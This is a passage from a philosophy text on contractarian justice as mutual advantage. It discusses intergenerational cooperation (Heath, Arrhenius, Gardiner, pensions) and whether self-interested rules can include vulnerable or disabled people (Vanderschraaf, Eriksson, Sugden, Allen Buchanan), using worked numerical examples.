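Now suppose that the people alive between 2000 and 2020 can use a fertiliser that raises the payoff for helping from 2*x* to 3*x*. The field then returns to normal until 2080, when the soil dies permanently. Heath argues that using the fertiliser would be irrational. Nobody can gain from cooperating after 2080, so people alive between 2060 and 2080 have no later harvest to lose, and they all refuse to help. People alive between 2040 and 2060 can foresee this, so they have nothing to lose by refusing either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to 2000. Cooperation collapses at once, and the people who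 hoped for a larger harvest get 3 each.

This reasoning from the last period back to the first is called *backward induction*. Heath argues that it gives every generation a threat against all earlier ones, because a foreseeable refusal to cooperate, even in the distant future, undermines cooperation now. He concludes, in words Arrhenius quotes, that only a policy "fair to all future generations" is sustainable.

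Heath argues that the living avoid damaging the soil because they want to go on eating. He does not claim that they owe posterity anything, and he sees it as an advantage that his argument avoids Parfit's non-identity problem. Our policies affect which people will be born, so it is hard to say that a policy harms future people who would not have existed without it. Heath does not need to claim that anyone is harmed. But his argument gives us reason to protect future people only as long as damaging their world is bad for us.

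### Damage that leaves cooperation intact

Heath considers policies that permanently destroy the gains from cooperation. Arrhenius changes one detail of the example so that the fertiliser makes the soil useless only between 2080 and 2100.

A person born in 2060 will live through the bad years and see the harvests after 2100. If she helps between 2060 and 2080, she gets 4 in that period, 3 in the bad years, then 6 and 9, for a total of 22. If she refuses, she gets 5 at first and 3 in each later period, for a total of 14. A person born in 2040 also gets 22 by helping between 2060 and 2080, and 17 by refusing. Both keep helping, so cooperation does not break down and nobody punishes the people who used the fertiliser.

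Arrhenius's payoffs also show who gains and who loses over a whole lifetime, assuming that people were already cooperating before 2000.

| Year of birth | Without the fertiliser | With the fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 27 | 30 |
| 1960 | 27 | 30 |
| 1980 | 27 | 30 |
| 2000 | 27 | 28 |
| 2020 | 27 | 22 |
| 2040 | 27 | 22 |
| 2060 | 27 | 22 |
| 2080 | 27 | 24 |
| 2100 | 27 | 27 |

All four people alive when the fertiliser is used gain from it, including the youngest. They gain 10 between them, while the next four people lose 18. Gauthier's chain relies on younger people to object to what their elders do, but here the younger people also benefit and so have no reason to object. The person born in 2020 has a reason, and his life overlaps with those of three of the people who gained. Yet if he refused to help them as soon as he could, he would end with 16 instead of 22.

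People could use the fertiliser again in 2100 and keep doing so for ever. Each time, the extra corn would leave some later people worse off, but they would still find it worthwhile to cooperate. Similarly, Gosseries (2008) observes in *Theories of intergenerational justice* that every generation might rationally accept a rule that lets the stock of resources gradually deteriorate.

Cooperation can survive a period of damage only if someone is alive both before and after it, because otherwise nobody will help beforehand for the sake of later harvests. Arrhenius calculates that if *g* generations are alive at once, cooperation can survive damage lasting *g* − 2 generations. With four generations in an eighty-year life, the limit is two periods, or forty years. Heath's model has eight generations. If each covers ten years of the same eighty-year life, the limit is six periods, or sixty years.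 The difference comes only from how the theorist divides people into generations, and Arrhenius sees no obvious way to do this that is not arbitrary.

Damage can last for ever if it leaves people some small gain from cooperating. In another of Arrhenius's examples, the fertiliser permanently lowers the payoff from cooperation to slightly more than 3, the amount each person gets when nobody cooperates. Someone who gets 3.1 in each of four periods ends with 12.4, compared with 27 for her ancestors. If she refused to cooperate, she would end with 12, so she has good reason to keep working in the field even though she also has good reason to resent her ancestors.

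Heath counts a policy as depletionary only if it will eventually make cooperation worse for people than no cooperation at all. Arrhenius points out that the living can also reduce what people get without cooperation, by emptying the rivers of fish and the forests of game. Suppose the fertiliser lowers that baseline from 3 to 0, and lowers the payoff from cooperation to 1. Later people will cooperate because they must do so to survive. Heath's test therefore doesn't count the policy as depletionary, even though it leaves people who cooperate with less than their ancestors could have had without cooperating. Unlike the labourer in the previous section, who had to accept worse terms because his own plot failed, the later generation is weakened by the same people who benefit from its weakness.

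### Whether later people would refuse unfair terms

Heath knew that self-interest could sustain unfair arrangements as well as fair ones. One possible answer relies on Gauthier's view of who counts as rational. *Morals by Agreement* distinguishes people who will accept any terms that leave them better off than no agreement from people who accept only terms that are fair or nearly so. Gauthier thinks it is rational to be in the stricter group, and Heath points out that such people would reject every unfair policy, even one that left them slightly better off.

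But Gauthier's case for such a disposition depends on people being translucent to one another, and nobody alive in 2000 can know the disposition of someone who will be born in 2080. By the time she is born, the soil is already damaged, and her strictness can only lose her the little that remains.

A better answer depends on what people expect. If everyone in the cornfield expects a general refusal to help after anyone uses the fertiliser, each person does best to join it, because she would get 2 by helping alone and 3 by refusing. This makes the expectation come true. The person born in 2000 would then get 18 from that year onwards by using the fertiliser and 27 by leaving it alone. Those born in 1960 and 1980 would also lose if it were used. Only the oldest person would gain, because she would die before the collapse.

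Arrhenius therefore slightly overstates his case when he says it would be irrational for later people to refuse to help. Refusing would be irrational if they expected others to keep helping, but not if they expected others to stop. Heath's problem is that an expectation of forgiveness is equally self-fulfilling, and it leaves everyone alive after the damage better off. Self-interest is consistent with either punishing ecological damage or overlooking it, and the living, who choose first, would do better if it were overlooked.

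Heath writes that because game theory does not determine which stable arrangement people should choose, the theorist "is free, quite literally, to make something up". He proposes imagining a bargain between all the generations, who would share the gains roughly equally. Arrhenius finds this odd, because if an imaginary bargain alone determines what is fair, the theory no longer derives morality from self-interest. Heath himself notes that Gauthier later withdrew his claim that his bargaining solution follows from rational choice by itself.

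Gauthier also used an imaginary bargain to find a fair rate of saving. Weikard (1997), in *Contractarian Approaches to Intergenerational Justice*, objects that Gauthier gives every generation the same initial position and so assumes an equal split of the earth's resources. This leaves out the advantage earlier people have over later ones.

Weikard also asks what happens if each new generation insists on a fresh agreement, as Buchanan's islanders do when their relative strength changes. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the first generation has 100 barrels of oil. It uses 60 before the second generation grows up, and the two then divide the remaining 40 equally. The second generation uses 12 of its 20 barrels and divides the other 8 equally with the third, and so on. The first generation gets 80 barrels in total, the second 16 and the third about 3, so a share of the remainder may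 be worth very little.

Giving young people more power can even make matters worse. If the first generation expects to lose half of whatever it saves, it has a reason to use more oil while it is alone. Weikard finds that it would save most if its successors had no bargaining power, although it would then keep all the savings for itself. Replying to a similar argument from Sauvé, Heath says that once people have settled on a cooperative arrangement, it fixes the rational strategy for everyone who comes later, so nobody renegotiates. That is true inside his model, but outside it, young people who never agreed to the arrangement can propose another, and their elders may prefer a new deal to a fight.

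### Whether people reason backwards

Heath's threat of collapse also depends on people using backward induction, and Arrhenius has doubts about that. People would have to be highly rational, believe that others are equally rational, and trust this reasoning over several lifetimes.

The method also leads to strange conclusions in other cases. A professor tells her students that they will have an exam one day next week, and that on the morning of the exam they will have no good reason to expect it that day. The students reason that it cannot be on Friday, because by Friday morning they would know it was coming. Thursday is then the last possible day, so they rule it out for the same reason, and so on through the whole week. The professor then gives the exam on Tuesday, and the students are surprised. Arrhenius suggests that Heath's result may be another paradox of this kind, which would be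 a reason to distrust the method rather than a discovery about justice.

These doubts do not help future people. If backward induction fails, people may go on working in the field until shortly before the soil dies, and those who used the fertiliser will have had their extra corn without suffering for it. Heath's argument works only if people now suffer for a disaster that they will not live to see.

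Uncertainty weakens the threat too. Heath notes that his model does not require the human race to last forever, because people can also sustain cooperation when they do not know which period will be the last. By the same reasoning, they may keep cooperating under a policy that will ruin the soil at some unknown date. Much environmental damage is similarly hard to date, since nobody knows exactly when a fishery or an ice sheet will collapse.

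Laboratory evidence offers Heath little support. In *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment*, people played a simple game of this type and also wrote down strategies for it. Most chose safe strategies that ignored what earlier players had done, and so punished no one for it, even after the experimenters had recommended a trigger strategy. A short game among strangers is weak evidence about how whole societies behave, but it shows that not everyone naturally adopts the strategy on which Heath relies.

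### Generations that never meet

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2009), in *A Contract on Future Generations?*, argues that contract theories face a more severe problem between generations than the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both parties would gain from a binding agreement to cooperate. Suppose, however, that generations never overlap, and that each can either clean up its pollution or leave it to the next. Every generation except the first would gain if they all cleaned up. The first would have to clean up and get nothing in return, so it has no reason to agree. If it does nothing, the second generation faces the same choice, because nothing it does can change what it inherited.

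Repeating the game does not sustain cooperation between generations that never meet, because they never play it together. In Gardiner's phrase, "causation runs only in one direction", so future people can receive something from us but cannot give anything back.

Gauthier and Rawls postulate chains to bridge this gap, but Gardiner judges both inadequate. Arrhenius's examples show one way a chain of self-interest can break. The people in the middle have to pass the complaint back, but they may have profited from the damage, or they may lose more by complaining than by keeping quiet. Climate change fits this pattern well because people who burn cheap fuel share its benefits with their children, and much of the harm will come after both generations have died.

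Rawls links the generations through the affection people feel for their descendants. Arrhenius and Andersson explain in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations* that people who cared only about the next generation might do the best they could for their children by using up resources that their grandchildren will need. Affection protects the grandchildren only if parents also care about what their children care about, so that concern passes down the family. Barry complained that Rawls had added the assumption of affection merely to bring in future generations.

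Gardiner concludes that philosophers must either rethink contract theory or devise a new one specifically for generations.

### Pensions and the atmosphere

Heath returned to the subject in 2013 with a more practical argument, which Reglitz (2016) discusses at length in *The Practice-Independence of Intergenerational Justice*. Heath argues that people can receive their benefit from someone other than those they helped, as long as "cooperating now induces someone else to cooperate later". He calls this *indirect reciprocity*, and his main example is a pay-as-you-go pension scheme. Today's workers pay retirees' pensions and expect people now at school to do the same for them. If workers stop paying, they destroy the expectation on which their own pensions depend.

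Such a scheme must have no foreseeable end, because a generation that expected to be the last would pay in and get nothing out. Heath infers that each generation depends on an indefinite line of successors, and that the circumstances of justice therefore hold between us and all future generations. He also points out that this kind of cooperation is already common. American spending on Social Security and Medicare alone exceeded 8 per cent of GDP.

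Some evidence suggests that people respond to threats from those who come after them. In his 1997 paper, Heath describes Canadians of the baby-boom generation who wanted to pull out of the Canada Pension Plan. They had paid in so little that the plan would have transferred a huge amount of wealth to them from younger people. Many came to expect that younger people would refuse to pay, which gave them a reason to leave first. The unfair arrangement began to unravel much as Heath's model predicts. But the younger Canadians were already alive and able to refuse to pay.

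Heath (2025), in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, admits that pensions are much more complicated than he had realised. A pension protects people against outliving their savings, but members of their own generation who die early provide that protection. Generations cooperate with each other through retirement itself. Workers in rich countries give up about 20 per cent of their earnings and expect to live in reasonable comfort for some eighteen years without working. They cannot store the food and nursing they will need, so even someone with large private savings holds only a claim on goods that younger people will have to produce. Younger people could refuse to honour that claim, for instance by letting inflation destroy its value.

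This correction strengthens Heath's case in one respect, because it means that everyone who hopes to retire depends on younger people, with or without a pension. Younger people could use that leverage for more than pensions. Heath suggested in 1997 that a generation could make its cooperation depend on other matters, such as population policy. Young people might similarly refuse to support a generation that had polluted their air.

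They might not do so for the sake of people born much later. In *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, the economist Antonio Rangel distinguishes goods that pass from young to old, such as pensions, from goods that pass from the present to the future, such as education and a clean environment. A worker who supports a pensioner can hope to be supported in turn, but a worker who keeps carbon out of the air for people in 2200 can expect nothing from them.

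Mintz-Woo (2023), in a review of Heath's *Philosophical Foundations of Climate Change Policy*, develops this objection from Barry. Someone sends a basket of goods down a river, and the grateful person who finds it sends another basket further down. Heath would have to call this indirect reciprocity, even though nothing comes back upstream. Leaving a penny at a shop counter is different because you might one day find a penny that someone else has left. Mintz-Woo concludes that Heath is left with general advantage, which is close to utilitarianism, in place of mutual advantage. A utilitarian can ask the first person to send the basket because it will do more good downstream, but a mutual-advantage theorist has to show what that person will get for it.

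Reglitz argues that even pension schemes are less secure than Heath supposes. Later generations may become rich enough to prefer saving for themselves, or so small that supporting their elders becomes a heavy burden, as people expect in Germany and Japan. He quotes Barry's description of arrangements based on mutual advantage as "no more than truces". More fundamentally, a pension scheme does not settle how much of the earth's resources its members may use. Heath accepts that climate change raises questions about the terms of cooperation between generations, but a scheme can pay every pension on time while its members emit large amounts of carbon.

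The overlap between generations gives the living a selfish reason to raise and educate the people who will support them in old age, and to leave them healthy enough to work. Those people will have a similar reason to look after their own successors. If people can reason that far ahead, the overlap also gives the living a reason not to do anything that would visibly end all cooperation within a few generations. But it gives them no reason to prevent damage that begins after they are dead and leaves the survivors still needing one another. The young, too, are safe only while the old depend on them. If old people could get food and care without young workers, the daughter in Arrhenius's example would no longer need the nephew, and nobody would have a selfish reason to save £10,000 for him.

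## Attempts to include the vulnerable on grounds of mutual advantage

Suppose Agnes and Bert gain from working together, and Dora cannot contribute. They could feed her and still gain, but the requirement that people contribute in order to benefit lets them leave her out. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argues that mutual-advantage theory does not need that requirement. In his view, a society whose members follow rules for mutual advantage can extend the benefits to everyone, including people who cannot contribute.

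Mutual-advantage theorists already hold that people who keep the rules receive the benefits and that people who break them lose the benefits. As Eriksson explains, this can make the contribution requirement look redundant, but it does not cover people who can do neither. Dora, for example, was never able to help with the harvest, so she has not refused to. Vanderschraaf's four conditions for a mutual-advantage theory do not settle whether she gets a share, so a theorist who excludes her has added the contribution requirement as a further condition. Vanderschraaf replaces it with a weaker one, that people must contribute if they can.

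Vanderschraaf thinks the main danger is that the theory then includes too much. If beings can receive the benefits of justice without contributing, people might have to extend those benefits to embryos and some animals. He later suggested that a community would probably limit membership to human beings, because that boundary is easy to notice. This may be a good prediction, but skin colour is also easy to notice, and Hume's colonists used it as their boundary.

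### The Provider-Recipient game

Vanderschraaf supports his view with a game, which he develops further in *Strategic Justice* (2019). He argues there that rules of justice are conventions, meaning stable solutions to problems that have more than one. A solution is stable, or an *equilibrium*, when nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour.

The members of a community meet in pairs, with new partners each period, and nobody knows which period will be the last. In any period a member may be active or inactive, and chance assigns the roles:

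- A *provider* produces a good and decides how much of it to offer her partner.
- An *active recipient* can accept the offer or refuse it. If he refuses, he destroys the good and neither of them gets anything.
- An *inactive recipient* can do nothing, so the provider simply keeps as much as she likes.

Economists call the first kind of meeting an ultimatum game and the second a dictator game. Only active recipients have any leverage. Dora is always inactive, so all her meetings with providers are dictator games.

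An invented example shows why selfish people might still want a rule that protects inactive recipients. Suppose the good is a loaf of bread. A whole loaf is worth 10 to the person who eats it, and half a loaf is worth 7, because the first half relieves the worst of the hunger. Over ten periods, a typical member is a provider five times, meeting three active recipients and two inactive ones. She is an active recipient three times and an inactive recipient twice.

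| Rule for providers | As provider, active partner (3 periods) | As active recipient (3) | As provider, inactive partner (2) | As inactive recipient (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share equally with everyone** | 21 | 21 | 14 | 14 | 70 |
| **Share only with active recipients** | 21 | 21 | 20 | 0 | 62 |
| **Keep the whole loaf** | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 50 |

The last row assumes that active recipients put up with getting nothing. If they refused, the providers would do even worse.

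The providers bake the same amount of bread under all three rules. Equal sharing gives the highest total because, like insurance, it moves bread from periods when a person has plenty to periods when she would otherwise have none. If half a loaf were worth half as much as a whole one, each rule would give her 50 and she would have no reason to prefer any of them.

### Punishing people who do not share

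Even under the best rule, a provider who meets an inactive recipient can gain 3 by keeping the whole loaf, and the recipient cannot retaliate. In Vanderschraaf's solution, other members retaliate instead. A person is *innocent* if she has always offered half to the innocent people she has met, and *guilty* if she has ever offered one of them less. Providers give half to innocent partners and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients accept offers from innocent providers and refuse every offer from guilty ones, however generous.

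In the example, a guilty member gets bread only when she is a provider and her partner is inactive. She would get 20 over ten periods instead of 70, an average loss of 5 per period. She therefore has no selfish reason to gain 3 by keeping a loaf from an inactive partner, as long as she expects to play at least one more period.

Dora has never been able to make an unfair offer, so she has never made one and counts as innocent. Every provider she meets, even one who cares nothing for her, gives her half a loaf. Vanderschraaf intends the inactive players to represent both the vulnerability everyone experiences at times and the fact that "some are vulnerable all their lives" (quoted in Eriksson).

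The typical member in the table gives to inactive people as often as she is inactive herself. Others may have to give more often than they are inactive. Vanderschraaf finds that even a provider whose partners are always inactive does better under equal sharing with everyone than under sharing only with active recipients, provided she is inactive herself more than 29.29% of the time.

A simple calculation gives the same number. Suppose she is a provider whenever she is active, and the value of bread to her rises with the square root of the amount. Half a loaf is then worth about 0.7071 of a whole one. Under equal sharing, she gets 0.7071 in every period. Under the other rule, she gets 1 when she is active and 0 when she is inactive. If she is inactive for a fraction *i* of the time, she averages 1 − *i*. Equal sharing is better for her when

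0.7071 > 1 − *i*, or *i* > 0.2929.

Someone who lived to eighty would have to be inactive for a little over twenty-three years. That isn't absurd if childhood, illness and frail old age all count. But a person in this position who was inactive for only a tenth of her life would lose by sharing with everyone.

### People who will never be providers

Eriksson accepts that people who are sometimes inactive can gain from a rule that protects the inactive, but she objects that they would gain more from a rule that protected only people like themselves. Suppose the typical member now plays an eleventh period, in which she is a provider and her partner is Dora.

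| Rule for providers | Member's total over eleven periods |
|---|---|
| **Share equally with everyone** | 77 |
| **Share equally with everyone except Dora** | 80 |
| **Share only with active recipients** | 72 |

Vanderschraaf compares the first rule with the third, and the first is better, but the second is better than both because it divides the same amount of bread among fewer people. The 0.2929 result does not help Dora either, because it concerns how often the provider is inactive. As Eriksson points out, the case that matters is one in which the recipient is almost always inactive.

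The others can exclude Dora only if they can recognise that she will never be a provider. If they could not tell her condition from a temporary illness, they would have to choose between the first rule and the third, and Dora would eat. Eriksson thinks that people can usually tell quite easily. The others would still share with most children and with people who were briefly ill, and they might agree to insure one another against later disability. Dora is therefore safe only while her neighbours are uncertain about her future, and she could lose the bread if they had a more accurate prognosis.

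Eriksson also asks why selfish people would punish someone for refusing to share with Dora. According to what game theorists call the *folk theorem*, a group can use suitable punishments to make almost any behaviour rational for each of its members. The players could just as well agree that nobody becomes guilty by refusing Dora, or even punish anyone who fed her. Vanderschraaf shows that the punishments he describes would work, but he does not explain why people who gain nothing from feeding Dora would adopt them.

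Some of the punishments also harm the person who carries them out. A provider who gives nothing to a guilty partner saves half a loaf, but an active recipient who refuses half a loaf from a guilty provider goes hungry for that period. As Eriksson describes the rules, the recipient would not become guilty by accepting it. Nobody has to make this sacrifice while everyone shares, but selfish people choosing a set of rules have little reason to risk losing 7 to enforce a practice under which they lose 3 each time they meet Dora.

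Vanderschraaf can answer that he set out to show only that self-interested people *can* agree to share equally, not that they will. Over the eleven periods, a member would get 60 if every provider kept the whole loaf, and 77 under the rule that includes Dora. Feeding Dora therefore passes if a rule only has to leave everyone better off than general greed would. Eriksson replies that people who choose 77 when they could have 80 are not acting from rational self-interest and need some other motive, such as altruism. A theorist who drops the contribution requirement because its result is unpalatable is relying on a moral judgment. Vanderschraaf made the same complaint about the rights in Gauthier's baseline.

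Eriksson seems right about this. "Contribute if you can" appeals mainly to people who already think it unfair to penalise someone for a disability. Agnes and Bert, who think only about grain, would have no reason to prefer it to "contribute or go without".

Vanderschraaf also describes his project as mainly explanatory, which Eriksson finds more promising. During human evolution, sharing with everyone in need may have been less of a burden than keeping track of who would recover. People could then have developed a general inclination to share, and the few who never contributed would not have made it disadvantageous. This might explain why most people think that Dora should eat, but it does not give Agnes a selfish reason to feed her when Agnes can easily see that Dora will never work. Eriksson (2024) still holds that none of the replies to the vulnerability objection solves the problem.

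### How compassion and self-interest can work together

Sugden had studied a similar game, based on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker fell ill, the others in his group held a collection for him. In Sugden's model, one randomly chosen worker is sick each period, and each of the others decides whether to contribute. A contribution costs the giver much less than it is worth to the sick man. A worker who fails to contribute when he should loses his good standing, and the others won't help him if he falls ill. He regains it by making the next contribution the rule requires. If the group is likely to stay together long enough, each worker does best to contribute as long as the others do.

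Sugden then adds a few workers who can fall ill like anyone else but can never contribute, and the group always treats them as in good standing. The practice remains stable if there are not too many of them. He agrees with Vanderschraaf up to this point, but thinks it "self-evident" that the contributors gain nothing from their relationship with those who cannot contribute. If mutual aid grew out of agreements between pairs of selfish people, like Hume's two farmers, nobody would have made such an agreement with someone who could never return the help.

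People might later include that person for other reasons. Sugden thinks it a small mental step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". The contributors have created vital insurance for themselves, and it would be inhumane to deny it to someone who, through no fault of their own, cannot contribute. Once everyone expects the more generous rule, each contributor has a selfish reason to follow it, because he would lose his good standing by refusing.

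This is a more convincing account of how a selfish Agnes might come to feed Dora. Her neighbours need enough compassion to adopt the rule, but they do not need to feel it every time they hand over a loaf. Agnes needs none while the others enforce the rule. The arrangement would be vulnerable, though, if the contributors openly discussed whether to stop supporting people who would never contribute, because self-interest would favour stopping and only their compassion would weigh against it.

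Sugden calls the duty to help such people a duty of humanity, but he doesn't think this makes it weaker than a duty of justice. On his reading, Hume distinguishes the two by what causes people to feel obliged, not by how strict the obligation is. A father's duty to care for his children is as strict as a debtor's duty to pay. Eighteenth-century British law also required each parish to support its destitute inhabitants, using local property taxes. So people can enforce a duty without calling it one of justice, and someone in Dora's position may be able to rely on more than her neighbours' passing kindness. But the people who pay for her support can repeal the law, and the theory of mutual advantage gives them no reason to keep it.

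### Impossible, not guaranteed or improbable

*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates three claims that critics often run together: that mutual-advantage rules cannot protect the vulnerable, that they are not guaranteed to, and that they probably will not. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first claim, because one example of self-interested people keeping a rule that feeds someone like Dora is enough to show that such a rule is possible.

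The game cannot answer the second claim, because the same players could settle on a rule that leaves Dora out. The article accepts that mutual-advantage theorists can offer no guarantee, and concludes that they must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. They could fairly say that no theory of justice can guarantee good behaviour, but critics can ask instead for a guarantee that Dora has a claim, whether or not her neighbours honour it. The game does not guarantee her a claim, but Barry's theory does, as does any other theory on which justice requires equal basic concern for everyone, vulnerable or not, wherever questions of justice arise.

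A mutual-advantage theorist will reply that she hoped to do without the assumption of equal concern. That is a reason not to start from it. But if her argument leads to equal concern in some situations and not in others, she still has to explain why Dora's claim should depend on how many people share Dora's condition, or on how easily others can recognise them.

How likely inclusion is depends largely on facts about how much care people need, how many will never contribute, and how confident everyone else can be of never joining them. Eriksson's argument suggests that exclusion is likely among selfish people who can identify the permanently inactive. Real people are not wholly selfish, so they are more likely to include the vulnerable, though partly for reasons unrelated to mutual advantage.

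A rule may reliably feed Dora without treating her as someone to whom the others owe anything. According to the article, people could benefit the vulnerable because they owed it to one another, or merely by accident. In Vanderschraaf's game, the other players punish a provider who cheats Dora, but she has no part in the decision. If they all agreed to forgive the provider, she would still be hungry, and the theory would give her no ground for complaint.

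### Protection through people who care

Another way to protect Dora is through someone who loves her. The philosopher Christopher Morris distinguishes the primary moral standing of parties to the agreement from the secondary standing that others can acquire because those parties care about them. Suppose Dora is Bert's sister, and he refuses to work with Agnes unless they first set aside 3 sacks for Dora. Agnes would get 10 sacks by working alone and 11.5 by accepting, so she has a selfish reason to help feed Dora even if she doesn't care about her.

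But Agnes can bargain too, by saying that Dora is Bert's concern and offering him the 7 sacks he would get if Dora did not exist. If he accepts and feeds his sister from his share, he is left with 4 sacks, the same as he could have grown alone. He has then given up his whole gain from cooperation, while Agnes keeps her 13 sacks. Bert might get better terms by holding out, but he has more to fear than Agnes if the talks fail, because his sister would starve. Selfish bargainers therefore have good reason to leave the burden of care with those who love the person in need. Dimock's worry about people who feel affection for others applies to Bert, even though he loves Dora rather than Agnes.

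Vanderschraaf rejects secondary standing as an answer to the vulnerability objection because it makes justice depend on partiality. Eriksson agrees and adds that secondary standing would protect only some vulnerable people. Most parents love their severely disabled children, but many of those children will outlive their parents, and not all will find friends or partners who care about them as much.

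She also considers the suggestion that vulnerable people contribute by giving love to those who support them. Some people are not affectionate, and others are surrounded by people whom nobody could love. Even where the affection is real, the arrangement would be dangerous. A dependent man would have to keep his carer feeling loved to eat, while the carer could abuse him without losing any of her share.

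A theorist who relies on love must also decide what to do about other feelings. Gauthier excludes all such feelings, while Vanderschraaf allows altruistic preferences. Van Schoelandt notes that the philosopher Michael Moehler explicitly allows envy and hatred as well. If Bert's love for Dora can bring her into the agreement, it's hard to see why Agnes's hatred of her should not help to keep her out. A theorist could admit only the kinder feelings, but would need a moral reason to do so.

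The philosopher Andrew Cohen develops a more flexible version for animals. He argues that people who care about animals can agree on norms that protect them. Animals then get their standing from human agreement but still have claims to direct consideration. This standing can come in degrees, because people may give an animal's welfare some weight but much less than their own.

Degrees of standing could protect Dora's coat, which Gauthier's theory gives Agnes no reason to leave alone. People who cared only a little about Dora might decline to pay for her food but still agree not to take her coat, since they would give up almost nothing by agreeing. A general norm would also protect her after Bert's death. But the amount of protection would still depend on how much other people cared about her, so she would have the weakest claim where she most needed one.

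### Trust as a contribution

Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, think the exclusion of disabled people stems from the idea that making a contract means bargaining. They trace that idea to nineteenth-century law, which required each party to receive something in exchange. Under an older understanding, people needed only a sufficient reason for their agreement, which could be concern for someone else. Silvers and Francis propose treating the social contract as a way of building trust. Disabled people who cannot bargain can still trust others and be trusted.

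On this account, a person need not return a benefit to whoever helped her. Her relationships contribute to a climate of trust that benefits everyone who cooperates in it. Silvers and Francis want disabled people to be active participants in this process. They think theories of care and of capability tend to treat disabled people only as recipients.

They also point out that excluded people sometimes need something else before a share of goods. In Tennessee, county officials stood by laughing while a wheelchair user failed to crawl back up the courthouse stairs after a recess, and the man was then jailed. A larger income would not have given him access to the court.

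According to Beaudry (2021), in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, the best contractarian case for including people with severe intellectual disabilities is that we learn most about a person's fairness by watching how she treats people who can neither reward nor punish her. Gauthier's theory requires people to be able to recognise one another's dispositions, and such observations would help them do so. Suppose Bert wants to know whether Agnes would keep her word if she could safely break it. He learns little from her good behaviour towards him, because she needs his help with the harvest, but he learns much more if she keeps a promise to Dora, who can neither reward nor punish her.

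But Bert mainly needs to predict how Agnes will behave towards him. As Beaudry notes, people use the word "trust" for different things. People can "trust" that someone will take a purse left on a busy station platform, meaning only that they can predict it. Beaudry doubts that the trust people need for stable cooperation is the same as the trust they share with someone who has a severe intellectual disability. If everyone in the valley keeps agreements with contributors and ignores people like Dora, Bert has no reason to think that Agnes will cheat him because she ignores Dora too. Her conduct towards Dora worries him only if he already expects decent people to treat Dora better.

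Feeding Dora uses up 1.5 of Agnes's sacks, so Agnes has a selfish reason to do it only if Bert's added confidence is worth more than that to her. Eriksson doubts that the extra trust would usually be worth as much as the support given. Disabled people are not all especially trusting, and able-bodied people can contribute to a climate of trust too.

Beaudry objects more generally that when people include someone for such indirect benefits, that person's status is only derivative or contingent. Dora would get her grain because she was a useful test of her neighbours' characters. If Bert could judge Agnes just as well by how she treated her dog, which eats much less, the argument would no longer give Agnes a reason to feed Dora.

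## Who decides what counts as a contribution

The attempts to include Dora all treated her inability to contribute as a fact about her alone. But whether a person can contribute also depends on what work the people around her do and how they organise it. In his 1990 essay "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice", the philosopher Allen Buchanan (not the economist James Buchanan) used this point to object to every theory that limits justice to contributors. Part of the essay appears in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004).

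### One impairment in two economies

Allen Buchanan imagines a person with a mild intellectual disability and dyslexia. In a highly literate society, where people cooperate through written instructions and contracts, this person may be unable to take part. Among hunters and gatherers, the same impairments might hardly matter. He adds that complex societies often classify people as incompetent in general, not just at particular tasks, and bar them from making contracts, managing property and sometimes marrying. Many of these people could participate fully in a traditional peasant village.

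A complex economy can also include people whom a simple one would leave out. Gauthier wrote in 1986 that nobody wants to face the cases in which the services a disabled person needs "exceed any possible products". Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, reports a reviewer's reply that in many cases, such as that of the physicist Stephen Hawking, it is far from obvious that the services would exceed the products. Hawking would have had little to offer a band of hunters, but he could work in a society with universities, powered wheelchairs and speech synthesisers.

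The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) distinguishes the *medical model*, which attributes a disabled person's limitations mainly to the impairment, from *social models*, which attribute them mainly to buildings, customs and institutions that suit other people. Hardly anyone defends either view in its extreme form. A wheelchair user can work in an office with a lift but not in one with only stairs, whereas severe and unpredictable pain would limit a person almost anywhere.

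Some people could not contribute as much as they receive under any arrangement. Beaudry notes that many organisations train people with intellectual disabilities for work, but thinks that some would still not be profitable to include. He is also not persuaded by the suggestion that people who need care contribute by creating jobs for carers, because it assumes that society should pay for the care, and another industry could provide jobs if jobs were all that mattered.

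Allen Buchanan's argument therefore does little for Dora, but it matters a great deal to people who could contribute if others organised the work differently. Suppose Agnes and Bert have a neighbour, Edith, with the impairments he describes. Edith can follow spoken instructions but not written schedules, and Agnes and Bert can run their farm using either.

| | Harvest without Edith | Harvest with Edith |
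|---|---|---|
| **Spoken instructions** | 17 sacks | 20 sacks |
| **Written schedules** | 23 sacks | 21 sacks |

With spoken instructions, Edith adds 3 sacks. With written schedules, her mistakes cost the others 2.

### Choosing the scheme of cooperation

Agnes and Bert do best if they use written schedules and leave Edith out. Under the contribution requirement, she then gets nothing, although she would have been entitled to a share if they had chosen spoken instructions. The requirement can't determine which they should choose, because nobody can tell who the contributors are until there is a scheme.

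Allen Buchanan argues that the choice of a cooperative scheme is itself a question of justice. Edith's interests conflict with those of Agnes and Bert, and whoever decides how much skill people need to take part also decides whose interests count for more. A theorist who relies on contribution can work out what the members of a given scheme owe one another, but cannot judge whether the scheme unjustly excludes anyone.

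Allen Buchanan doubts that protecting the less able is the only motive for excluding them, though people often give that reason. If it were, they might well choose a simpler scheme that more of the less able could join. The more able also want the larger output of a complex scheme, without the disruption that less able members would cause.

A mutual-advantage theorist may answer that everyone should bargain over the scheme before adopting it. Edith could then offer the 3 sacks she would add under spoken instructions. But Agnes and Bert don't need her consent to use written schedules, so they have no reason to give her anything for it. The theorist could instead count anyone who would be productive under some workable scheme as a potential contributor. That would include Edith, but it would leave Agnes and Bert with less grain, so the theorist could not justify it by saying that it benefits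 them.

Other people accept the contribution requirement because they find it fair, whether or not it is advantageous. Allen Buchanan thinks a more limited principle is plausible, namely that in some voluntary projects only those who help to make something may claim a share of it. But one can accept this and still hold that everyone has a right to some minimum of society's resources. The appeal to fairness is especially weak in Edith's case, since it seems plainly unfair to organise the harvest so that she cannot help and then deny her grain because she didn't.

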